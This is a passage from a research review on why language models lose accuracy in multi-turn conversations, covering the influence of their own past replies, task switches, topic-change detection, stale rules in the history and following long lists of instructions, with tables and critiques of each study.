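Deleting Kimi-VL-A3B's replies raised its accuracy by 6 points, while replacing them with "Noted." lowered it by 13, so a meaningless placeholder can evidently lower accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues also used a placeholder, so some of the harm they found, perhaps including the harm to DeepSeek, may come from the repeated "Acknowledged" replies rather than the loss of useful text.

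Suresh and colleagues also greyed out the video frames that contained the relevant evidence, and compared the effect with greying out the same number of irrelevant frames. Losing the relevant frames mattered much less in split conversations than with a single prompt. When the researchers deleted the earlier replies, all seven models in this test regained some sensitivity to the evidence. This suggests that models answer partly from their own earlier replies instead of the video. However, a model that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose, which could account for some of the difference.

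### When past replies are needed

In real conversations, users often refer to what the model has written. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for references, then complains that "the second one is not working". Without its earlier list in the context, a model can't identify which reference the user means.

The test used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, with GPT-5 as the judge. When the four models were given only the user's messages, only one produced answers about as good as with the full history. When a one-sentence summary replaced each past reply, three did. About 36% of the later messages were new, self-contained requests, and on these the past replies made little difference. On follow-up requests, GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of comparisons when it was not given the past replies.

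Past replies sometimes caused errors in these conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a classifier, flagged 14% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies for carrying over something unwanted from an earlier one. In one conversation, a user asked to replace UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, with another method called t-SNE, and the new code kept a UMAP setting. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged errors in the three main categories disappeared. They conclude that the errors came from the content of the replies rather than the length of the context, but this result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. The length-matched test by Li and colleagues is better evidence because it measures whether the answers improved.

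The quality of the earlier replies also matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, compares how models perform when the history contains their own replies and when it contains GPT-5.5's. In one group of tests, GPT-5.5's replies helped other models respect constraints that were easy to overlook, apparently because the replies restated those constraints. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the replies and kept the user's messages. In another group, models usually did better with GPT-5.5's replies, or with none, than with their own. The loss of useful content might also explain why neutralizing replies hurts performance on Python code, where an earlier draft is often a good starting point.

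### The intent-mismatch explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that models can still solve the task but misjudge what the user wants. They split the probability of a response R to a conversation C into two parts, summing over the things I that the user might want:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

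P(I | C) is the model's inference about the user's intent, and P(R | I) is its ability to carry out a known request. On this account, only the inference fails. Training rewards models for giving helpful answers rather than asking repeated questions, so a model that receives a vague request guesses what an average user would mean. A larger model would better guess what the average user means but not what this particular user means, so Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling cannot solve the problem.

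GPT-5.2's average score on the four right-or-wrong tasks fell from about 91% with fully specified prompts to 48.5% in split conversations. The researchers also tested whether forgetting was to blame by giving GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns, but its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. It reached 73.9% when another model rewrote the conversation as one clear request.

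In one of the math conversations in Huang and colleagues, a model misjudges the user's intent. The task is to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party that ended with 10 quarts left. The user says that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, and GPT-5.2 answers 4 gallons, which is correct so far. The user then says that 16 students each drank 2 quarts. GPT-5.2 takes this as a replacement for the earlier fact and answers 10.5 gallons instead of the correct 12. A person could easily make the same mistake, since a new figure straight after an answer sounds like a correction. A listed prompt would contain no earlier answer to correct, and GPT-5.2 got 12 gallons when its earlier replies were removed. So the two explanations overlap, because a premature answer can make the user's next message ambiguous.

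However, part of the theoretical argument doesn't fit the experiment. Liu and colleagues write that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. This is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has supplied all of it.

Their formula also assumes that, once the user's intent is clear, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the model's answer. If so, restating every requirement in a final message should bring the score back to that of a single prompt, even with the old replies still in the context. Laban and colleagues tried this on the right-or-wrong tasks. GPT-4o rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when a single prompt listed every requirement, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4. The restatement recovered about half of the loss, even though the final message also told the models that their earlier answers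 were wrong.

Removing the model's past replies while leaving the user's messages in fragments also recovers only part of the loss on math and video questions, and very little on average across the six tasks of Li and colleagues. Neither the past replies nor the fragmented messages explain the whole loss on their own. In the video experiment, deleting the replies helped four models more than restating the question did, and helped the other two less.

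Rewriting clarifies the user's intent and removes the model's past replies at the same time, so its success doesn't show which of the two changes helps. The model that answers sees only the rewritten request, and one of the example rules for the rewriter is to take facts from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

The claim about scaling looks too strong. In the video experiment, OpenAI's o3 kept 94% of its single-prompt accuracy in split conversations, while InternVL3.5-8B kept 60%. Recent models have also lost very little on split Python tasks. The losses would not vary this much if ambiguity imposed a fixed penalty on every model.

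### Evidence from internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used them to study why some behaviours persist from one reply to the next. They gave three open models chains of related questions and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. They measured persistence as the sum of two probabilities:

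T = P(present now | present before) + P(absent now | absent before)

T is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. The amount by which T exceeds 1 is the increase in the probability of a behaviour when the previous reply also showed it. T was about 1.12 for factual errors, so an error in one reply made an error in the next about 12 percentage points more likely. For refusals, the increase was almost 60 points.

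Simhi and colleagues then measured the angle between the model's average activations with and without a behaviour. The wider the angle, the more persistent the behaviour tended to be (a correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets). They describe this as a "geometric trap" that keeps a model in its current behaviour, but the link faded when consecutive questions were on unrelated topics.

The trap is a weak explanation for wrong answers. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 for factual errors. The questions in each chain were also similar, so a model that knew little about a topic would get several in a row wrong even if its earlier replies had no influence. The researchers tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by holding the question fixed and varying what came before it. The increase for factual errors was then only about 3 points, which suggests most of the apparent persistence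 came from the similarity of the questions.

Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B's activations in the split tasks themselves. In matched comparisons, replacing a reply changed the activations at later user messages slightly more when the replacement improved the final answer than when it made no difference. But when they restored the original activations, the improvement did not reliably disappear, so the changed activations may be a by-product rather than the cause. The amount of attention the model gave a reply also did not predict whether replacing that reply would help.

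## Switching topic or task within a conversation

In a split conversation, every message belongs to the same request. Huang and colleagues found that in real conversations, people also use one chat for unrelated things. A task switch is a request that differs in kind or topic from the earlier turns. After a complete switch, the model needs nothing from those turns, so it should answer as well as it would in a new chat.

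### Early tests

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues gave four models a history of up to six examples of one task, followed by a request for a different task. The tasks were summarizing news articles, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about tweets, and answering multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra or human aging. Every answer in the history was correct, so the models' own earlier mistakes could not explain a drop in performance.

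The algebra questions showed some of the largest effects. The first row gives each model's accuracy with no history, and the other rows give the relative change after six earlier examples.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 31.3% | 58.6% | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| News summaries | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
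| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

These percentages overstate the effect of switching. The algebra test had only 99 questions, and three of the four models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Mistral's 23% drop amounts to about five questions. The results were also noisy. GPT-3.5 lost 14% after the questions about tweets in this set of results, but gained 6% in another set with the same history length. Film reviews are a steadier test, since the models labelled about 90% of them correctly. On these, the switches changed accuracy by between −5% and +3%.

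Some switches raised scores. GPT-4's score on the questions about tweets, for example, rose by 26% after a history of film reviews. That score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so the one-word labels in the history may have raised it by making GPT-4's answers shorter.

Gupta and colleagues also wanted a measure that works without knowing the right answer. Their task-switch sensitivity compares how likely the model is to give its no-history answer with and without the history. For a request u, a history h and the model's most likely answer r* with no history, it is

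τ = average of log [ P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h) ]

Suppose a model labels a review "positive" with probability 0.8 when it has no conversation history, and with probability 0.2 after six algebra problems. The log ratio is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If the probability for a second review rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the log ratio for that review is −0.22, and the average of the two is 0.58. A positive value means the history makes the model less likely to repeat its original answer, and zero means no change on average.

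The measure is a poor guide to lost accuracy. Its highest reported value, 31.5, came from Llama 2 answering algebra questions after other algebra questions. This involved no switch, and accuracy fell by only 1%. The measure uses the probability of the reply's exact text, so a history that changes an answer's wording or layout can produce a large value even if the chosen option stays the same.

Answer format also affected the scores. The models had to put their answers between tags, and some failed to do so more often after a switch. Neither the length of the earlier replies nor the similarity of the two tasks explained the losses well.

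Switches between text and images can look far more damaging. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, four models did 19% to 43% worse on image tasks after five text examples than after five examples of the same image task. On text tasks after image examples, the drop was only 1% to 8%. However, two of the three image tasks ask for short answers about photographs, so examples of the same task show the model what sort of answer to give, and text examples usually don't. Changing the kind of reasoning required made no clear difference.

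### Changed subject or longer history

A conversation that changes subject is usually longer than a single question, so either the new subject or the extra text could make the answers worse. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately. They put between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The earlier turns were either ordinary chats between people and chatbots, science and math questions with answers, or questions and answers on subjects such as history and law.

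In the study's most striking result, Gemini Flash's score fell from 47.6% with no history to 12.8% after 64,000 tokens of questions on other subjects, a relative drop of 73%. Random guessing would score about twice as high as 12.8%, so a decline in the model's science ability can't alone explain the result. In this condition, the instructions for answering appeared only once, at the top of the conversation. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that the main problem was formatting, which stopped the scoring program from finding the chosen option. When they repeated the instructions next to the final question, Gemini Flash scored 43.8%, a relative drop of 8%.

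Averaging the published scores of all six models makes it easier to separate subject from length. With no history the average is 46.2%.

| Earlier turns | Instructions for answering | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Next to the question | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Science questions | At the top and next to the question | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Other subjects | At the top and next to the question | 44.5% | 43.4% |
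| Science questions | Only at the top | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| Other subjects | Only at the top | 36.3% | 27.6% |

When the instructions were next to the question, a change of subject moved the average score by less than one point, and making the history sixteen times longer lowered it by at most about one point. Differences this small could easily be noise, since individual scores often varied by two or three points between runs. Having any history lowered scores by two to five points, and most of that drop was already present at 4,000 tokens. Changing the subject and lengthening the history had large effects only when the instructions were far from the question, and each then made the other's effect worse.

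The effect of length alone is hard to test because something has to fill the extra space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used blank space or hid the filler from the model, and accuracy still fell. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) suggests that these kinds of filler themselves lower accuracy. A small Qwen model scored 59.1% on a general-knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% after 4,096 tokens of neutral, readable text, 53.9% when the same text was hidden, and 36.0% when the filler was blank space. Long hidden or blank stretches are rare in training, so tests that use them probably overstate how much a long but ordinary chat lowers accuracy.

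### Shorter reasoning in newer models

The models in those early tests answered without a separate reasoning stage. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five newer models that reason before they answer. Each model attempted a problem either alone or in the second turn of a chat, after an independent problem. The table shows accuracy in percent and average reasoning tokens, first for the problem alone and then for the second turn.

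| Model | GPQA accuracy | GPQA reasoning tokens | Olympiad math accuracy | Olympiad reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 → 83.8 | 12,364 → 4,722 | 74.5 → 67.0 | 28,771 → 17,404 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 → 78.5 | 3,638 → 1,353 | 72.7 → 71.0 | 9,240 → 7,530 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 → 72.5 | 10,762 → 4,476 | 73.8 → 69.3 | 24,180 → 19,831 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6 → 88.7 | 12,927 → 3,334 | 82.8 → 82.5 | 23,090 → 21,693 |
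| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 → 73.2 | 11,121 → 4,669 | 74.8 → 72.8 | 29,615 → 30,421 |

All ten accuracy scores fell, by an average of 4.4 points on GPQA and 3.2 on olympiad problems. Two or three of the drops are small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. One earlier problem from the same test was enough to lower accuracy, so the loss doesn't require a dramatic change of subject.

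The models reasoned much less in the second turn, especially on GPQA, where they used 58% to 74% fewer tokens. They mainly cut back on checking their answers. On easier math problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 5.5% sooner in the second turn, but its reasoning after that was 21% shorter.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning just meant that the model had found a more direct solution. They took nearly complete reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from the same point with different text earlier in the context. The model finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone, and 46% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before it. They saw the same tendency with an unrelated earlier turn. So the surrounding text makes the model stop sooner even when the reasoning so far is identical.

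The effect on scores depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cut its reasoning on GPQA by 74% and its score fell by less than a point, so most of its checking was apparently unnecessary. Kimi K2 Thinking cut its reasoning by 58% and its score fell by more than eight points.

### Noticing a change and dropping old turns

A model could handle a task switch badly because it doesn't detect the new topic, or because it detects the new topic but still uses the earlier turns. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Beyond Continuity*. They joined the opening turns of one conversation to the opening turns of another, so they knew exactly where the topic changed. Some conversations were factual questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and others were personal chats between people with invented biographies.

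At each user message after the first, the model had to write a short answer, label the message as a new topic or a continuation, and list the earlier messages that were relevant. At a splice the correct list is empty. The over-carry rate is the share of topic changes at which the model still lists at least one old message. If I is the set of topic changes and L(t) is the model's list at change t, then

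over-carry rate = (number of t in I for which L(t) is not empty) / (size of I)

The table shows this rate next to a detection score (F1), which combines the share of real changes the model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Factual: detection | Factual: over-carry | Personal: detection | Personal: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 0.55 | 95% |
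| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 78% | 0.63 | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0% | 0.62 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0% | 0.71 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 1% | 0.70 | 11% |
| o3 | 0.97 | 0% | 0.76 | 31% |

GPT-4o-mini had the best detection score on personal chats and the worst over-carry rate. Its score alone doesn't prove that it noticed the changes it failed to act on, but the published figures make it possible to work back to the approximate counts. Each model has one F1 score for new topics and another for continuations, and both depend on the same total number of labelling errors E. If c is the number of correct labels of one kind, then

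F1 = 2c / (2c + E)

The personal chats contain 330 splices among 2,340 scored messages. Solving the two equations suggests that GPT-4o-mini missed about 8% of the splices, yet it listed old messages at every one. The same calculation suggests that o3 missed about 30%, close to its over-carry rate of 31%. GPT-4o-mini seems to have kept the old turns even when it detected a change, whereas o3 usually dropped them.

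For the factual conversations, the same calculation implies from Phi-4's two scores that it caught almost every splice but wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the continuations as new topics. Most of the other models' errors on these conversations were also false alarms. Sinha and colleagues instead describe models as often missing topic changes, and say this of Phi-4 in particular. In a real chat, a model prone to false alarms would be more likely to drop context it still needed than to keep using context from an old topic.

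False alarms may partly explain another of the study's findings, that later changes are harder to detect. Detection scores fell for most models when the researchers moved the splice from the second user message to as late as the twentieth. But a model that catches every change and wrongly flags 5% of other messages would have an F1 score of 0.89 with five other messages per conversation and only 0.67 with twenty. Falling scores alone therefore don't establish that later changes are harder to detect. Sinha and colleagues also report that GPT-4o flagged a smaller share of the late changes, so the effect is probably real for at least that model.

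Cue phrases such as "switching gears" or "on a different note" raised every model's detection score. On personal chats, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.76 to 0.86 for o3. On the same chats, o3's over-carry rate, the share of changes at which it still listed old messages, fell from 31% to 18%. The phrases barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which still listed old messages at 97% of changes.

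The over-carry rate is a strict measure. Carrying over one old message counts as much as carrying over the whole conversation, and the prompt included no instruction to return an empty list for a new topic. The personal chats also change speaker at the splice. A real user who changes the subject is still the same person, so something they mentioned earlier may well be useful.

The study tests detection and selection. The models also wrote an answer at every turn, but nobody scored those answers. A model that lists an irrelevant message might still answer perfectly.

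### Which old material does harm

An experiment with GPT-4o gives some idea of how much an unrelated turn harms the next answer. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 85 questions on medicine, finance and law that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone, then put one of three exchanges before each question: a correct one on an unrelated subject, an incorrect one on an unrelated subject, or an incorrect one on the same subject. The correct, unrelated exchange reduced the accuracy of the final answer least, and the incorrect exchange on the same subject reduced it by far the most. Even the small loss after the correct, unrelated exchange may partly be chance, because questions chosen for their good answers tend to score a little lower when asked again.

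Task switches may therefore do the most harm when they are partial and the old material still looks relevant. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 350 such cases. In one, the user first works on a safety-critical system whose output must follow a strict XML template. Later, the user asks for the battery voltage from a line of text as a plain number, for a quick local check that is explicitly not for production. The correct answer is 11.84, but with the earlier conversation in its context, the model wraps the number in the full production template.

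GPT-5.2 graded the replies on correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. Adding the history lowered Gemini 3 Flash Preview's average score from 87.1% to 47.0%, and Qwen3-30B's from 85.8% to 77.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried four memory systems, which store extracts from past conversations and insert the ones that seem relevant. With all four, both models still scored lower than they did without any history, although the best system raised Gemini's score to 74.7%.

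A control experiment shows that the misleading old rule caused the failures. On a subset of the cases, the average score was 92.3% with no history, 94.4% with a similar history that lacked the rule, and 31.1% with the rule included. The length of the history mattered much less, since a quarter of it already lowered the score to 36.0%.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. On that subset, correctness fell from 97% to 45% when GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and from nearly 100% to 70% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same replies. The two judges evidently scored right answers in the wrong format differently. Wang and colleagues designed the cases as a stress test and left out phrases such as "ignore previous rules", so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users run into the problem.

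Memory systems can also carry details across separate chats. *PersistBench* (2026) defines cross-domain leakage as a stored fact from one area of a user's life, such as health, wrongly affecting an answer about another, such as finances. The definition excludes cases where the fact is relevant. A model that never used stored facts would have no leakage, so the benchmark also includes cases where using one improves the answer.

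Results for more recent models suggest that much of a long history makes little difference. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) tested personalization, where the model needs information from the user's past conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% with both the full history and the most relevant 5% of it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 2.8 points lower with the 5%. An oracle selection, made with information a real system would not have, beat the full history. The researchers take this as evidence that irrelevant history does harm, but part of the oracle's advantage may come from the extra information.

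### A controlled model of interference

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied interference in a much simpler system. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers from examples. Each example pairs an input (x₁, x₂) with an output y, and one of two rules connects them:

linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

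The weights w₁ and w₂ are hidden and change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer them from the examples. If the weights are 1 and 2 and the input is (3, 1), the linear rule gives 5 and the quadratic rule gives about 6.35.

The researchers showed each network up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for one more quadratic output. With no linear examples, three or more quadratic examples were usually enough for an almost perfect prediction. Each added linear example tended to increase the error, and additional quadratic examples reduced it by less and less. The same pattern appeared when the order was reversed. However, when there were very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones helped slightly.

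The order of training also affected recovery. Networks that learned the linear rule first and the quadratic rule second recovered fastest from a switch to quadratic examples, and networks that saw the two in random order recovered least. But the first group did much worse when the switch was from quadratic to linear examples. They had partly forgotten the linear rule, so some of their apparent resilience was a bias toward the rule they had learned last.

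Rød and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to large language models. Their networks never saw a switch within a sequence during training, and nothing in the input indicated that the rule had changed. By contrast, a user who asks for the capital of France after an hour of algebra makes the change of task obvious. The experiment more closely resembles the XML template case, where the model must infer from the request whether the old rule still applies.

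## Many instructions in one prompt

In the XML template case, the model followed a rule that no longer applied. A prompt can also contain dozens of rules that all apply at once, such as a word limit, a required heading and a list of words to avoid. Developers often build up such lists in a system prompt. If the model drops a rule, it gives no warning, and the response may look fine to anyone who doesn't check it against the list.

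### Two ways to count success

The follow rate is the average share of individual instructions that a response satisfies, and the all-instructions rate is the share of responses that satisfy every one. If m responses each have n instructions, and s(i, j) is 1 when response i satisfies instruction j and 0 otherwise, then

follow rate = (1 / mn) Σ_i Σ_j s(i, j)

all-instructions rate = (1 / m) Σ_i [ s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, n) ]

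Suppose a model follows each of 20 instructions 96% of the time, and breaking one doesn't change its chance of breaking another. The follow rate is 96%, but the all-instructions rate is only 0.96 to the power 20, or 44%. So a low all-instructions rate on a long list doesn't show that the instructions interfere with one another. But if the follow rate falls as the list gets longer, and the mix of instructions stays the same, then either the instructions interfere with one another or no single response can satisfy them all.

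The 44% figure assumes that failures are independent. As with worst-case accuracy, the all-instructions rate is higher when failures coincide and lower when they are spread out. With 20 instructions and a follow rate of 96%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 96%.

How often a model satisfies every instruction also depends on whether the instructions are equally difficult. A model that always follows one instruction and follows another half the time has an average follow rate of 75%. Squaring that gives an estimate of 56% for satisfying both, but the model does so only 50% of the time. When a prompt has many instructions, one very hard instruction can keep nearly every response from satisfying them all while barely lowering the average follow rate.

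### Up to ten compatible instructions

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested models on writing tasks, each with between one and ten compatible instructions. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, has 216 tasks, such as a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and 15 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas.

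The table shows results for five models. The two "expected" columns give a follow rate raised to the tenth power, using either the rate for a single instruction or the rate for ten.

| Model | Follow rate, one instruction | Follow rate, ten | All ten, expected from the single rate | All ten, expected from the rate for ten | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
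| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | under 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. If it had followed each of ten instructions independently at that rate, it would have followed all ten 54% of the time. It did so only 21% of the time because it followed each instruction less often when given ten at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each instruction almost as often in a list of ten as it did one at a time, so most of its decline came from the small chance of missing each instruction adding up over ten.

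Harada and colleagues repeated this calculation more carefully, using a separate success rate for each kind of instruction. Multiplying the rates for instructions given alone produced an estimate that was off by 34 points on average from the true rate of following all the instructions. Multiplying the rates for the same instructions in lists of ten produced an estimate that was off by only 2 points. Failures within a response were therefore close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow when given alongside others.

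Their second benchmark, StyleMBPP, adds up to six style rules to short Python problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when it was given all six. It still followed 80% of the six rules on average, but only 1% of its programs satisfied them all. The cause may be another rule that requires the MIT License notice, a standard legal text whose lines are very long unless the model wraps them. GPT-4o followed 94% of the six rules on average and satisfied all of them in 68% of programs, almost exactly the rate expected if it followed each rule independently of the others.

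### Hundreds of instructions

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested many more instructions by making them all alike. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 exact words, such as "accountability". They ran 20 models five times at each list length. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them.

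The follow rate declined in three ways as the lists grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every word until the lists reached 150 words or more, then began to omit some. The rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell steadily. Those for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 7% to 15%, perhaps partly because a business report contains a few of the words anyway. The reasoning models also slowed down. The average time for o3 rose from 26 seconds with 10 words to 220 seconds with 250.

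The 68% figure is now out of date. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026), the monitoring company Arize reran the test and found that current models included nearly all of the 500 words. It then tried longer lists drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half on a list of 2,000. Arize also retested three of the original models and got results within about 10 points of the published ones, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the improvement.

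A model that includes each required word 99% of the time will still miss about 50 words in a report that requires 5,000, and it has almost no chance of including them all. Some models also failed in new ways at these lengths. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

GPT-5.5 looks much weaker in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Vasileva gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions of 36 kinds, after using a program to remove combinations that no response could satisfy. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15, but when given seven instructions, it satisfied them all less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half with three instructions or fewer.

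The two results are compatible because the tests use different kinds of instructions and different metrics. A required word has to appear only once in the report, and the model can add it without disturbing the rest. Many of Vasileva's instructions apply to the whole text, such as avoiding a certain letter or keeping every word to eight characters or fewer, so one slip anywhere counts as a failure. The threshold of one half refers to the all-instructions rate, which is much stricter than the follow rate in IFScale.

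Vasileva summarizes the average follow rate for k instructions with a simple formula:

follow rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added instruction lowers the average follow rate to about 92% of its previous value, which gives 41% for eight instructions. If every model followed each instruction 41% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than one response in a thousand would satisfy all eight. The actual figure was 5.7%, because some models follow far more instructions than others. For example, if one model follows 80% of instructions and another follows none, their average follow rate is 40%. But the first model satisfies all eight about 17% of the time, so on average the two models satisfy all eight over 8% of the time.

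Some of the low scores may also reflect how the models formatted their answers. The models were supposed to put the answer between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire reply, which could include stray reasoning. Kimi K2.6 left out the tags a third of the time and scored below half with just one instruction, which seems implausibly low as a measure of its ability.

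### Why perfect responses disappear

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Every prompt included five rules that set the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and a range for the word count, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows the all-instructions rate.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
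|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

No model wrote a perfect essay when given 120 or 160 rules, a result Eliav calls a hard floor. The models may still have followed most of the rules. Even with only 80 independent rules, a model that followed each one 95% of the time would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time.

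Still, the decline is steeper than multiplication alone would produce. If the model followed each rule independently, doubling the number of similar rules would square the rate at which it follows all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 would then have fallen from 94% with 10 rules to 88% with 20, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The rules are not all similar, but that makes the gap harder to explain, since Eliav describes the five fixed rules as harder than the word rules that fill the longer lists. Some of the loss likely comes from a harder task, because the essay has to fit more required words into the same word limit.

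### Order, presentation and omissions

When a model drops instructions from a long list, it may tend to drop those near the end. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured this as

order effect = error rate in the last third of the list / error rate in the first third

The ratio was close to 1 for short lists and highest at around 150 to 200 words, then fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models above 300. The paper interprets the later fall as a shift from favouring early instructions to failing throughout the list. The fall is also partly arithmetic, because a model that misses 80% of the words in the first third can miss at most 100% of those in the last third, which limits the ratio to 1.25.

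Order made almost no difference in Vasileva's lists of up to twelve instructions, which agrees with the small effect on short lists in IFScale. The direction of the effect also varies between models. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was better at including words from early in the list, while Llama 3 8B was better with later ones.

Eliav also varied the format and placement of the rules. No model did reliably better with headings and bullet points than with plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's follow rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 points. With 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's follow rate was 18 points lower when the rules were written as continuous prose than when they were written as plain lines. In many of these failures, it returned no essay, only a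 fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking. No other model showed a comparable drop.

Most errors on long word lists are omissions. IFScale distinguishes omitted words from altered ones, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for every one it altered. The ratio was lower for o3 and o4-mini, which more often wrote a related form. Both count as failures, though a reader might mind an altered word less than a missing one.

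### Conflicting instructions

Real lists sometimes contradict themselves, because different people add rules at different times. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, therefore picked instructions at random from a pool of 22 and made no attempt to remove contradictions. A program checked every response. On requests for advice, follow rates fell as follows:

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
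|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Under the independence baseline, all three models would have stayed at about 96%. To find out which instructions caused trouble, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 possible pairs. For instructions A and B, they calculated

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

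P(A) and P(B) are the model's success rates when given each instruction alone, and P(A and B) is the rate at which it satisfies both when given them together. For example, when given only one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote valid JSON (a strict data format that programs can read) and gave three numbered citations 90% of the time. The expected rate for satisfying both was therefore 90%, but the actual rate was only 10%, an interaction of −0.80. Some pairs had a positive interaction. The model often followed an instruction to name sources more reliably when it came with another instruction, perhaps because a required section gave the model somewhere to put them.

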